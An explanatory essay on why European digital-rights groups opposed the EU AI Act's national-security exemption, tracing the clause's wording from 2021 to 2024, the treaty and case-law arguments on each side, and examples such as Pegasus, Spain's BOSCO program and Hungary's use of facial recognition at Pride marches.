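# Why European digital-rights groups opposed the EU AI Act's national-security exemption

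## What the AI Act exempts and how the wording changed from 2021 to 2024

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents member-state governments, negotiated the final text and adopted it in 2024. Article 2(3) contains the national-security exemption, which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the Act. From 2022 to 2024, a group of digital-rights and human-rights organisations campaigned against this exemption. They called it a blanket exemption, meaning that it covers a whole category of purposes without a case-by-case test of necessity or proportionality. They argued that it would let states use surveillance and biometric AI without the Act's safeguards.

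Those safeguards depend on risk. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or scraping faces from the internet and CCTV to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, many of which an annex lists by use, remain legal but need technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements before the system reaches the market. Police forces, border guards and asylum offices use many of these systems, including tools that estimate whether someone will reoffend, weigh the reliability of evidence or help to decide visa applications. Other AI systems carry light transparency duties or none. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, its press summary of the December 2023 political deal, puts the top fine for breaking a ban at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover,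 whichever is higher.

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on providers and deployers, either of which can be a company or a public body. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. A firm that sells face-matching software to a ministry is a provider, and the ministry is a deployer. An agency that builds software for its own use is both.

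Four organisations recur in the campaign. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) works on the law around civil society and civic freedoms, and European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of European digital-rights groups. Access Now works worldwide on digital rights, and Amnesty International on human rights in general. They often published together or on each other's sites. ECNL, for instance, warned in a guest article on EDRi's site, *Potential loopholes in the AI Act could allow use of intrusive tech* (2023), of a "huge regulatory gap" if negotiators left military, defence and national-security AI out of the law. Two months later, Amnesty International's open letter *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (2023) called on the Council to regulate AI used by police, migration authorities and national-security authorities. The letter grouped these three uses together,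 whereas the Act treats them differently, which has caused a good deal of confusion in the press.

### Outside the Act, or excepted within it

The Act does not apply to a system that falls under Article 2(3), so the system is exempt from the bans, the high-risk requirements, the registers and the fines. A law-enforcement exception, by contrast, lets police, under certain conditions, do something the Act otherwise bans or restricts, and the rest of the Act still applies.

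The best-known case is live facial recognition, which the Act calls "real-time" remote biometric identification. This means identifying people at a distance, as they pass, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Article 5 bans police from doing this in publicly accessible spaces, except for a few objectives. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* reproduces the text that the Council tabled in the last round of negotiations in December 2023. Under that text, police could use the technology to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack, or to find suspects in a listed set of serious crimes. Before each use they needed a judge's authorisation, limited in time, place and persons. They also had to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system and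 notify a supervisory authority, which would report to the Commission every year. In an emergency they could start first and ask the judge within 48 hours. If the judge refused, they had to stop and delete the results.

Negotiators adjusted details after that draft, but the exception kept the same basic structure. The national-security exemption has no comparable conditions. Suppose a city police force scans a railway station for a murder suspect, and an intelligence service scans the same station with the same software, exclusively for national security. The police scan must serve one of the objectives in Article 5, and the police must get authorisation. The intelligence service does not have to meet either condition because the AI Act does not apply to its scan, though national constitutions and other laws may.

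The line is harder to draw for terrorism than this example suggests. EU case law treats terrorism as a typical threat to national security, which it understands as protecting a state's essential functions from activities that could seriously destabilise it. But the Article 5 list also includes preventing a terrorist attack, as police work. Police work falls under the Act and concerns public security, meaning protection against crime and serious disturbance in general.

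### The clause, version by version

The exemption began as one short sentence about the military. The table compares five of its wordings on the points campaigners cared about.

| Text | Purposes or activities exempted | Limited to "exclusively"? | National security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Military | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Council general approach, December 2022 | Military, defence, national security | No | Exempt |
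| Council presidency draft, 24 November 2023 | Military, defence | No | Member-state competence, together with public security |
| Council text for the last trilogue, December 2023 | Military, defence | Yes | Member-state competence |
| Consolidated draft, 21 January 2024, and final Act | Military, defence, national security | Yes | Member-state competence and also exempt |

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (24 November 2023) sets several versions of Article 2(3) side by side. The Commission's version of April 2021 exempted AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Under that wording, the Act would still have covered an intelligence service's surveillance software, although a government could have pointed to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility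 of each member state.

Even in this version, the scope of the military exclusion was unclear. ECNL (2022) asked whether it also covered activities that need no lethal force, such as peace-keeping, conflict prevention or helping other countries to fight terrorism on their own territory. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in the second half of 2021, had already added national security to the exclusion in its November 2021 draft, a first partial compromise on Articles 1 to 7 of the Act.

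The next two Council presidencies, France and the Czech Republic, continued the work, and ministers adopted a common position, the "general approach", on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), which contains the text of that position, dropped the word "exclusively". The Act would not apply to AI systems "if and insofar" as someone sold or used them for activities outside the scope of EU law, "and in any event activities concerning military, defence or national security". Governments also added the words "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so that a private contractor would be exempt along with the agency that hired it. A second paragraph extended the exclusion to systems not placed on the EU market but whose output was used in the EU for the same activities.

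Dropping "exclusively" changed how the Act would treat software that a company sells to both the police and an intelligence service. Under the Commission's wording, the Act would cover the whole product because it is not exclusively military. The Council's wording bases the exclusion on the activity, so it exempts the intelligence service's use but not police use. "Activities concerning" national security is also a looser phrase than "purposes", since many activities could be said to concern it.

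Parliament's own position, adopted on 14 June 2023, did not include a national-security exemption. In October the Council presidency, by then Spanish, listed the exemption among the Council's additions in a paper on the coming negotiations, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). In its November comparison table, the presidency left the cell for Parliament's version of Article 2(3) blank. These documents suggest, though only indirectly, that Parliament was content with the Commission's military-only clause.

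The two sides then had to settle this in trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The presidency's October paper suggested two compromises. The first used wording closer to the treaty, stating that the Act would be "without prejudice to" the member states' competences in defence and national security, "in line with EU law". The second kept the full exemption for defence but used softer wording for national security, taken from the Data Act, another recent EU law. The presidency also suggested mentioning the relevant court rulings in a recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law.

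By 24 November it had chosen the second option. It told the other governments that Parliament appeared to have "no flexibility" to accept the 2022 wording, and it split the clause in two. Military and defence activities stayed exempt. For national security, the draft provided only that the Act would not affect the member states' competences "concerning public security or national security". Public security is ordinary police work, so if that reference had survived, governments could have argued that the Act left their policing powers alone as well. The text that Henning published a couple of weeks later no longer mentioned public security.

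That December text restored the word "exclusively", exempting systems used "exclusively for military or defence purposes". It mentioned national security only in a separate sentence on competences. This difference matters particularly for companies. Exempting an AI system also frees its provider from the Act. But if the Act merely leaves a state's competence untouched, a company selling to that state arguably still has to meet the Act's product rules, because those rules bind the seller and leave security decisions to the state. Governments would have disputed this argument.

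Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December, after more than 37 hours of talks. They spent the last day on banned practices and national security, and Agence Europe reported that the Council seemed to have the upper hand on both. But the Council's own press summary still used the narrower wording, which exempted systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes and described national security as a member-state competence. The law journal eucrim described the deal in the same terms.

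Six weeks later, the exemption included national security. A consolidated draft dated 21 January 2024, which the law firm Schönherr circulated as *AI-Act Draft* (2024), exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" and also contains the sentence on competences. The draft leaked on 22 January, according to White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU’s AI Act leaked online* (2024), and the member states' ambassadors endorsed the agreed law on 2 February.

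So the three words entered the exempting sentence at some point between the Council's last published trilogue text and 21 January. They were most likely added after the deal, when officials turned the political agreement into legal text, because the Council still used the narrower wording when it announced the deal. But that announcement was a press summary, and it may have left out an addition that negotiators agreed in the closing hours. The drafts do not show who proposed the addition or on which day.

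The final Article 2(3) kept the addition, and *Recital 24*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, names the same three purposes. Compared with the 2022 general approach, Parliament had won back the word "exclusively", and "purposes" had replaced "activities concerning". The Council had won the exemption itself, including the words on the type of entity. The final clause still exempts a system only "in so far as" its supply or use fits the purpose. That wording is hard to reconcile with "exclusively" for a dual-use system, which is supplied for both an exempt purpose and a non-exempt one such as policing.

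### What the Council documents show

The public drafts show what changed but not which governments pushed for the changes. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) identified some of them in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, written for the journalism group Investigate Europe. They obtained more than 100 documents from meetings of Coreper, the committee of member-state ambassadors to the EU, and spoke to people who had been in the negotiations.

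According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the French position at a later meeting, which the journalists do not date. An unnamed source in the Parliament who took part in the talks told the journalists, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it."

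The word "maintained" fits the drafting history. The ambassadors unanimously approved the general approach that same day, with national security already in the clause, so France was defending an exemption that the Council had written. The minutes are good evidence of what governments wanted in 2022, but weaker evidence about the winter of 2023–24, when the wording changed for the last time. However, IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, written during the December talks, also described France as leading the countries that wanted a broad exemption.

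Maggiore and her colleagues are less exact about the law than about the politics. They describe the disputed clause as a proposal that only the military could conduct surveillance in public spaces, but the Commission's clause defined which systems the Act covered and did not authorise any surveillance. The Commission's proposal also already had exceptions for live facial recognition by police, in Article 5. They also write that police could now freely target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance if they "have national security concerns". A concern is not enough under Article 2(3), which requires that the use be exclusively for a national-security purpose. A police force that scans a march to find people who might break windows is doing law enforcement and has to comply with Article 5.

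## The legal argument: whether the EU treaties require a blanket exemption

The governments that wanted the exemption argued that the EU had no power to legislate without it. The EU has only the powers that its member states give it by treaty, and under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The governments concluded that an EU regulation cannot set conditions for how an intelligence service chooses, tests or uses software, whether the service wrote the software or bought it. On this view, the exemption only restates a limit that the treaty already places on the EU.

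Slovenia cited the EU treaties to justify the exemption in its November 2021 draft, and Recital 24 of the final Act does the same. The recital also cites the "operational needs" of national-security work, a policy reason that the legislature would hardly have needed if the treaties had settled the question.

### The groups' answer

The campaign's main legal reply was ECNL's *Artificial Intelligence Act Amendments*, published in March 2022. EDRi's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022) lists seven organisations that endorsed it: EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19, Electronic Frontier Finland, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Panoptykon Foundation.

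ECNL relied mainly on *La Quadrature du Net*, an October 2020 judgment of the EU Court of Justice. The French digital-rights group of that name and other claimants had challenged French and Belgian laws that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications, showing who contacted whom, when and from where. A companion case, *Privacy International*, concerned a British duty to hand such records to the intelligence agencies. Governments argued that these laws protected national security and therefore lay outside EU law. The court disagreed and held that the ePrivacy Directive, the EU's 2002 law on the confidentiality of communications, applied to them. In paragraph 99, the judges wrote that states may define their own security interests, but that the aim of protecting national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable" by itself.

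By 2020 it was settled doctrine that a government that wants to depart from an EU rule on security grounds has to show why it needs to do so in the specific case. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* (Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, 2024) traces this doctrine through earlier cases, including one that the Commission won against Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. Invoking Article 4(2) is therefore not enough to make EU law inapplicable, and to that extent the groups were right.

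They also used the Court's definition of national security, which covers only threats that could seriously destabilise a state (paragraph 135 of the judgment). The Court distinguished such threats from the general and permanent risk of disturbances and serious crime, which concerns public security (paragraphs 136 and 137). A threat to national security must be genuine and either present or foreseeable.

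The definition limits what a government can bring under the exemption, but it is not a reason to reject the exemption itself. It is also hard to reconcile with ECNL's claim that "there is no clear line between law enforcement and national security" where technology is concerned. ECNL argued that developers will not build one system for investigating a drug gang and another for a bomb threat. The Court's narrow definition protects people only if judges can apply that distinction in practice to keep the exemption narrow.

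Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, doubts that the distinction between national security and public security is workable. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) points out that EU law defines public security in nearly the same terms as national security, as protection against threats to institutions, essential services and the survival of the population. The main remaining difference is between a present or foreseeable threat and a permanent risk. A company can't apply that test when it puts a product on the market, because it doesn't know what threats its customers will face.

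The groups' best precedent was the Court's distinction, in paragraphs 101 to 104, between what a state does itself and what it obliges a company to do. EDRi's *Data retention, location data, cookie banners* explains that the ePrivacy Directive applies when the state makes private companies disclose data, but not when intelligence agencies act by themselves. Since intelligence services buy much of their AI from companies, the groups could argue that EU law should cover that AI too.

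But the same passage largely supports governments in a case close to the one campaigners feared most, where a security service runs its own software on images from its own cameras. The service is acting by itself, so the Court's reasoning would leave it to national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

A software vendor is also in a different position from a phone company. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou use the example of the American firm Palantir. Police in the German state of Hesse used its data-analysis software under a state law that the Federal Constitutional Court found unconstitutional in February 2023. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou ask what would happen if an intelligence service used a similar product. The vendor would supply the tool without handing over records about its own customers, so it is unclear whether *La Quadrature du Net* would bring the analysis under EU law. Douwe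 Korff, a legal scholar who has done work for ECNL, has argued that it could, because intelligence services share data with police forces and other bodies that EU law does cover. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou call this broader reading debatable.

ECNL's argument about the market does not depend on that reading. In its paper, ECNL argued that the AI Act sets minimum rules for products, mostly to ensure that they are accurate, robust and secure and work as specified. Governments could still set their own security policies, but the software they bought would have to meet the same standard as everyone else's. ECNL said that without common rules, the market would fragment and unreliable systems could end up in very sensitive settings. Stanford Law School's *The EU Space Act* (2026) makes a similar complaint about a national-security clause in the EU's proposed law on space activities.

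This argument also has a precedent, which Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou discuss for other reasons. In 2009 the Court upheld the Data Retention Directive, which required telecoms companies to store data for criminal investigations, as an internal-market measure. It reasoned that the directive regulated what companies stored and did not regulate police access to the data. (The Court struck the directive down in 2014 on other grounds.) The case concerned crime, but it suggests that the EU can regulate a company's conduct even when the state's interest in that conduct is security.

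The market argument works well for providers' duties, such as technical documentation and conformity assessment, but less well for the bans in Article 5. The ban on live facial recognition by police, for example, restricts what public authorities may do, while the software itself remains legal to sell. Applying such a ban to an intelligence service would mean regulating its operations, the area that Article 4(2) most plausibly reserves to the member states. Yet these bans were the safeguards the groups cared about most, and ECNL's main warning was that governments could bring banned systems back by citing national security.

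### ECNL's amendment and Korff's opinion

ECNL's proposed Article 2(3) kept an exemption for AI used exclusively in "operations having military or defence implications", carried out by military capabilities under the EU's common foreign and security policy. The quoted phrase comes from the treaty, which never uses the Commission's term "military purposes". Read literally, the exemption is very narrow, since an army on a purely national mission is not acting under the EU's foreign policy. ECNL may not have intended such a narrow exemption, because its draft recital also mentioned the member states' own defence policies.

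ECNL said that any national-security exemption should have to meet a test of strict necessity and proportionality in each case. The amendment contains no such test. Under it, exemptions for systems "used exclusively by Member States" for national security would not override EU law where an activity is subject to that law. But whether intelligence work is subject to EU law was itself disputed, and a judge could have read the sentence either way. The wording might have kept private contractors inside the Act, in line with the Court's distinction between states and companies.

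Korff, an emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University, went further in an opinion he wrote for ECNL in October 2022. According to ECNL's summary, he concluded that there cannot be a blanket exemption for national security, because any exemption must be proportionate and not undermine other EU law, such as the rules on the internal market and data protection. He also opposed exempting systems developed for military or dual use, and he wanted the Act to prohibit AI systems whose results nobody can explain or challenge. The planned exclusions would, according to the summary, create "a largely digital rights-free zone".

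ECNL presented the opinion as a follow-up to its paper, but Korff would not exempt military AI at all, whereas the paper would exempt it within limits. His position has some support in case law. In *Kreil* (2000), the Court applied the EU's directive on equal treatment at work to the German army, which had kept women out of armed posts. However, a rule on recruitment interferes much less with defence than a rule on which targeting software an army may use, and the Commission had left military AI out of the Act from the start. The demand to include military AI made it easier for governments to describe the campaign as an attack on their defence powers.

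Korff had a stronger case on Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies. He argued that the Act should cover them because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union reserves national security to the member states, but these agencies belong to the EU, so the governments' main argument does not justify exempting them.

### An exemption without Article 4(2)

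The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, negotiated its own Framework Convention on AI during the same period and adopted it in 2024. It has 46 member states and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. In August 2023 ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation*, written with the campaign Stop Killer Robots, warned that negotiators at both the EU and the Council of Europe were considering an exclusion for national security, and both bodies later adopted one.

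The Council of Europe's AI convention also has a national-security exemption, which Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union cannot explain because it does not apply to the Council of Europe. Governments evidently wanted an exemption for policy reasons too. This makes it harder to believe that the treaty left them no choice in the AI Act, though it doesn't disprove their reading of it.

The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, has no general exclusion for national security. A state may interfere with someone's private life to protect national security, but only if the law provides for it and the interference is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments some latitude here, but within limits. In *C.G. v Bulgaria* (2008), the authorities had expelled a man as a security threat because of alleged drug dealing. The court said that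 national security could not "be stretched beyond its natural meaning".

For this reason Vogiatzoglou finds the exemption in the AI convention particularly hard to justify. She adds that the convention reminds states of their existing human-rights obligations, under which every EU member state remains liable if its AI systems violate human rights. This safeguard mostly works after the event, when someone who knows or suspects they were under surveillance brings a case. The AI Act's conformity assessments and registers are supposed to catch problems earlier.

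The Council of Europe has since addressed national-security uses in a handbook on AI and human rights. ECNL's *Closing the national security gap in AI policy and regulation* calls it the first policy framework to deal with the loophole, but ECNL helped to shape the text, so it is partly praising its own work. The handbook is guidance and does not remove the exemption from the Council's AI convention.

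### Whether the Court's rulings forbid the exemption

It is easier to show that the treaty does not require a blanket exemption than to show that EU law forbids one. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned states that tried to escape an EU law already in force, whereas with the AI Act the EU's own legislature decided how far a new law would reach. Paragraph 99 of the judgment is about national measures and states' duty to comply with EU law, and an EU law creates no such duty for activities it does not cover. Earlier EU data-protection laws also excluded state security, and the Court interpreted those exclusions without annulling them.

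The legal argument then depends largely on whether the Court took its distinction between states and companies from the treaty or from the ePrivacy Directive, because the legislature can depart from a directive in a later law but cannot change the treaty.

The Court relied mostly on the ePrivacy Directive. Article 1(3) of the directive excludes state-security activities, but Article 15(1) lets governments restrict the confidentiality of communications to protect national security if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. The Court reasoned that Article 15(1) would be pointless if all such restrictions fell outside the directive, so it read the exclusion as covering only the state's own activities. Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou, who welcome the result, call the reasoning circular and "far from robust". It is also hard to apply to the AI Act, which has no provision like Article 15(1) for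 national security.

Paragraph 101 is even more awkward for the groups. In it, the Court explained why it had ruled in 2006 that the EU's 1995 data-protection directive did not cover airlines' transfers of passenger data to the American authorities. It said the directive had a broader exclusion, which applied to security-related processing regardless of who carried it out. So the judges accepted that an EU law could exempt companies as well as states if its wording was broad enough.

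In January 2021, less than four months after the judgment, a Council of the EU draft of a new ePrivacy Regulation excluded national-security operations "regardless of the person carrying out those operations", a phrase taken from paragraph 101 of the judgment. Twelve days later, the Council's negotiating mandate specified that this included "a private operator acting at the request of a public authority". The regulation never became law, and the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. But similar wording survived in the AI Act, as "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". Vogiatzoglou describes the AI Act's clause as an almost verbatim copy of the one governments first tried in the ePrivacy Regulation.

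In her view, those words arguably conflict with the Court's rulings because they leave out the distinction between purely governmental action and activities that involve private parties. She treats the case law as part of EU primary law, the treaties and principles that outrank a regulation, so it would override the Act. Rulings that interpret the treaties or the Charter do have that status, but it is doubtful that a distinction the Court drew largely from the wording of one directive does.

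Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou offer two better ways to limit the exemption. The first is for the Court, which has the last word on what counts as a national-security activity, to read the exemption narrowly without annulling it. The second is to rely on the Charter, which outranks the AI Act. Kosta thinks the Charter does not apply to national security because of Article 4(2), whereas Hijmans argues that EU fundamental-rights standards could in principle bind intelligence agencies. Even if Hijmans is right, a duty to respect privacy is not a duty to register every AI system or put it through the Act's conformity assessment, so the legislature could still leave those requirements out.

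Both sides therefore overstated their case. The treaty did not require the EU to exempt companies that sell AI to intelligence services, and the governments presented a political choice as a legal necessity when they said it did. Their argument was stronger for the services' own operations. The digital-rights groups could show that the exemption was broader than the treaty required, but not that it was unlawful.

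No case on Article 2(3) had reached the Court of Justice when Vogiatzoglou wrote in December 2024. The time limit for asking the Court directly to annul the clause had expired that autumn, so a test would have to come from a national court that refers a question or from the Commission suing a member state. Hungary seemed a possible test case in 2025, after it used facial recognition against protesters and three groups, including ECNL, urged the Commission to act. But Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* reported that Hungary had not invoked national security. Unless it does, judges could decide such a case on Article 5 alone, without ruling on the exemption.

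## The practical argument: surveillance relabelled as national security

The groups expected governments to abuse the exemption, whether or not it was lawful. They argued that a government could avoid the Act by describing ordinary policing or border control as national security.

EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), a guest article by the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, uses protests as its example. Suppose the police want to scan a demonstration with live facial recognition. Article 5 bans this unless they are pursuing one of the objectives it lists, and finding out who attended a march is not one of them. If the government then declares that the demonstration threatens national security, the ban no longer applies unless someone overturns that claim, and the scan can go ahead for that purpose with the same cameras and software.

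The conditions of the law-enforcement exception also no longer apply: the judge's authorisation, the impact assessment, the registration and the notice to the supervisory authority. The loss of authorisation is the most serious, because no other condition requires someone outside the police to check the reasons for a scan before it starts.

Relabelling a police or migration system as national security would hide it from regulators, but the public would not have seen its register entry anyway. The Act had already exempted police and migration authorities from the public register, as EDRi's *A dangerous precedent* points out. These authorities use a non-public section of the EU database instead. The public register, which Maggiore and colleagues list among the lost safeguards, is therefore a smaller loss than some accounts suggest.

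Under the Act, a government can claim the exemption without notifying anyone or giving reasons, and no authority certifies that a system qualifies. A false claim would still be unlawful, but someone would have to learn about the surveillance before they could challenge it in court.

### The warnings of 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, 68 organisations signed Amnesty International's open letter *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, which ECNL had drafted with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Civic Forum. The signatories were most worried about member states where courts and democratic institutions were already weak.

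The letter's demand was fairly moderate. Its signatories accepted that national security can sometimes justify restricting fundamental rights, and asked lawmakers to replace the blanket exemption with exceptions assessed case by case, in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Court's rulings. They did not specify who would make that assessment or whether it would come before the surveillance started. They also argued that national security has no commonly accepted definition, which invites abuse. The Court had defined it in 2020, but broadly enough to leave governments considerable discretion.

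On 29 November 2023, a week before the last trilogue, Amnesty International and 14 other groups wrote to the Council. They warned that authorities would use the exemption to claim that police and border AI should also escape the Act's protections. The worry was reasonable at the time, because the Council presidency's draft of 24 November still mentioned public security alongside national security. Nothing in the letter suggests that the groups had seen that draft.

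After Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition that campaigns for migrants and racialised people, said in a statement on EDRi's site that member states could now exempt themselves for "any activity they deem relevant for 'national security'". It added that "in theory" this could extend to any matter of migration or policing. This overstates Article 2(3), since a government's opinion does not settle whether a use is exempt. But it is more plausible as a prediction of how governments will use the exemption, because nobody checks that opinion in advance.

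In its own assessment, published that spring, ECNL counted the exemption among five fundamental flaws and repeated its earlier warning about banned systems, with mass biometric surveillance as the example, according to Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law*. Ella Jakubowska, EDRi's head of policy, called the exemption a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for countries and companies. Biometric Update's *Rights groups criticize EU AI Act for inadequate protections against potential abuse* quotes Mher Hakobyan, Amnesty's adviser on AI, as saying more generally that the EU had put the interests of industry and law enforcement ahead of people's rights.

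### Pegasus and other precedents

These were all predictions, so the groups had to support them with cases from outside the Act. The September letter cited Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments for fighting terrorism and serious crime. It breaks into a phone and gives the operator access to its messages, microphone and camera. Amnesty International and the other signatories pointed to the use of Pegasus in some EU member states against journalists, civil society and opposition politicians.

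Pegasus shows that selling a tool for security purposes does little to control whom its buyers target. It is weaker evidence about the AI Act, because the spying happened before the Act existed. The Act also regulates AI systems, so it would probably not have covered Pegasus, which is hacking software, even without a national-security exemption. But the case does weaken the argument, made in reply to the groups, that other laws provide enough protection. The European Convention on Human Rights and national constitutions already applied to the European governments that used Pegasus, and they did not prevent the spying.

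Tech Policy Press describes a Spanish case that is closer to relabelling. Since 2017 Spain has used a program, BOSCO, to decide who gets help with electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish civil-society organisation, asked for the source code in 2018, and the government refused on grounds of national security. It is hard to see how an electricity subsidy could affect the survival of the state. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected the government's argument and ordered the government to give Civio access. Serbia's government also cited national security to keep the country's equality commissioner from examining an algorithm that helps decide welfare payments.

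In both cases the government wanted to keep an algorithm secret, which is different from claiming that a law on AI does not apply. Serbia is also outside the EU, so the Act does not bind it. The Spanish case supports both sides to some extent, because the government stretched national security to cover a welfare program and a court corrected it seven years after Civio's request.

France has mostly extended its surveillance powers openly, by passing laws. Under a 2015 law, its authorities use algorithms to search communications metadata for signs of terrorism, and a 2024 law extended this, on an experimental basis, to foreign interference. The exemption very likely covers both uses, but neither is mislabelled, since counter-terrorism and counter-espionage are national-security work on almost any definition. When France authorised AI cameras to watch crowds at the 2024 Paris Olympics, it justified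 them on grounds of public security, not national security.

Ashwin Prabu and Marlena Wisniak of ECNL, who collected these examples for Tech Policy Press in February 2026, do not name any state that has relied on Article 2(3). They add that governments often classify such programmes, so the lack of a known case does not show that nobody uses the exemption. States also had few obligations to avoid at that point. The bans in Article 5 had applied for a year, but most of the duties for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect.

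McConvey (2026), in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*, reported that Italy had begun to use live facial recognition by 1 October 2026. This could be police work under the conditions of Article 5, so the use alone is not evidence that Italy relied on the national-security exemption.

### Hungary's Pride marches

Hungary has been the campaign's most prominent case since the Act passed. In March 2025 Viktor Orbán's government had parliament amend the country's laws on assemblies, petty offences and facial recognition. ILGA-Europe's *Annual Review 2026 Hungary* (2026) explains that the new rules banned gatherings that display content the Child Protection Act keeps from minors, including anything that "promotes" homosexuality. Hungary became the first EU country to outlaw LGBTI-themed assemblies, and organisers and participants could be fined.

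According to Civic Space Watch's *HUNGARY*, the amendments also let police use facial recognition for any petty offence, including jaywalking and attending a banned march. Previously, police could use it only for petty offences that could carry a custodial sentence. Parliament adopted the law in a single day.

ECNL, EDRi, Liberties and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union concluded in a joint legal analysis that the law probably breaches Article 5. heise online's *Pride parades* reports that Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, took the same view. Their case is strong if the police scan faces in real time, because attending a banned march is far less serious than the crimes Article 5 lists.

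The Act has much looser rules for police who record a march and identify people afterwards, which it treats as "post" remote biometric identification. Danes je nov dan warns in the EDRi article that police could use this to identify protesters even without suspecting them of a crime. Both live and later identification may have been available in Hungary. Civic Space Watch mentions the use of video footage from protests, and ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that people spotted facial recognition vans at the 2025 Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs.

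But the government justified the law as child protection, not national security, so Hungary is not a case of relabelling. The ban in Article 5 was already in force, and more than 40 organisations asked the Commission to investigate. A year later, ECNL wrote that the use of facial recognition in Hungary "remains unchallenged". A government that can ignore the ban without consequences has little reason to relabel its surveillance as national security. Narrowing Article 2(3) would not have helped the marchers in Budapest, but enforcing Article 5 might have.

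Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the April 2026 election with 141 of the 199 seats (eucrim, *Hungary*). That June, the police let Budapest Pride go ahead, although the law had not yet changed. In *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, Czene (2026) quotes Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, who suspected that the police had banned the 2025 march on Orbán's instructions and allowed the 2026 march because the government had changed.

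Hungary's parliament repealed the ban on "promoting" homosexuality on 13 October 2026 (Robson, 2026, *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*). The authorities had also dropped proceedings against the organisers of the 2025 Budapest march. The ban on assemblies depended on the Child Protection Act's list of forbidden content, so the repeal probably removes the legal ground for banning Pride.

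Hungary's new child-protection package does not appear to have changed the facial recognition rules. Vajdaság MA's *Elfogadta a magyar parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026) reports that the package passed by 139 votes to 51 and amended six laws. Ancsy (2026), in *Benyújtotta a kormány a gyermekek jogainak és biztonságának megerősítését célzó törvényjavaslatot*, lists the six laws in the government's bill, which cover child protection, advertising, criminal records, the media, schools and elections, and the law on facial recognition is not among them. Unless parliament has amended that law separately, Hungarian police can still use the technology for any petty offence, and the conflict with Article 5 remains.

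### What other laws still protect

The main reply to the groups is that other laws still apply to surveillance the AI Act exempts. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that he expected the Act's exemptions to have little effect in practice. Ekker describes himself as "very critical" of government algorithms, but he thinks it is wrong to conclude that whatever the Act exempts is allowed, because many national laws and constitutions protect fundamental rights.

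Legally, he is right. Article 2(3) exempts national-security uses from the AI Act but does not authorise surveillance. An intelligence service that needed a legal basis for scanning faces before the Act still needs one. Statewatch's *Automating Authority*, a critical report on AI in policing and border control, also notes that the Act is "without prejudice" to many other EU and national rules, and predicts a good deal of litigation over how these fit together, including over the scope of the exemption.

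Data-protection law is probably the most useful of these in everyday cases, because facial recognition needs both images and a database to compare them with. If a railway company gives its camera footage to an intelligence service, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the company's decision to hand it over. If the police supply photographs from their files, they have to follow the EU's data-protection directive for law enforcement. Governments can restrict data-protection rights for national security, but only in ways that are necessary and proportionate.

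These laws do not replace the AI Act, however, because they regulate the supply of the data and do not require an intelligence service to test its software for errors or have a person check each match. If the service uses its own cameras and database, the only protections left are national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

The Convention does apply to facial recognition. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the rights of a peaceful protester whom police had used the technology to track down in the Moscow metro, but the judgment came almost four years after his arrest.

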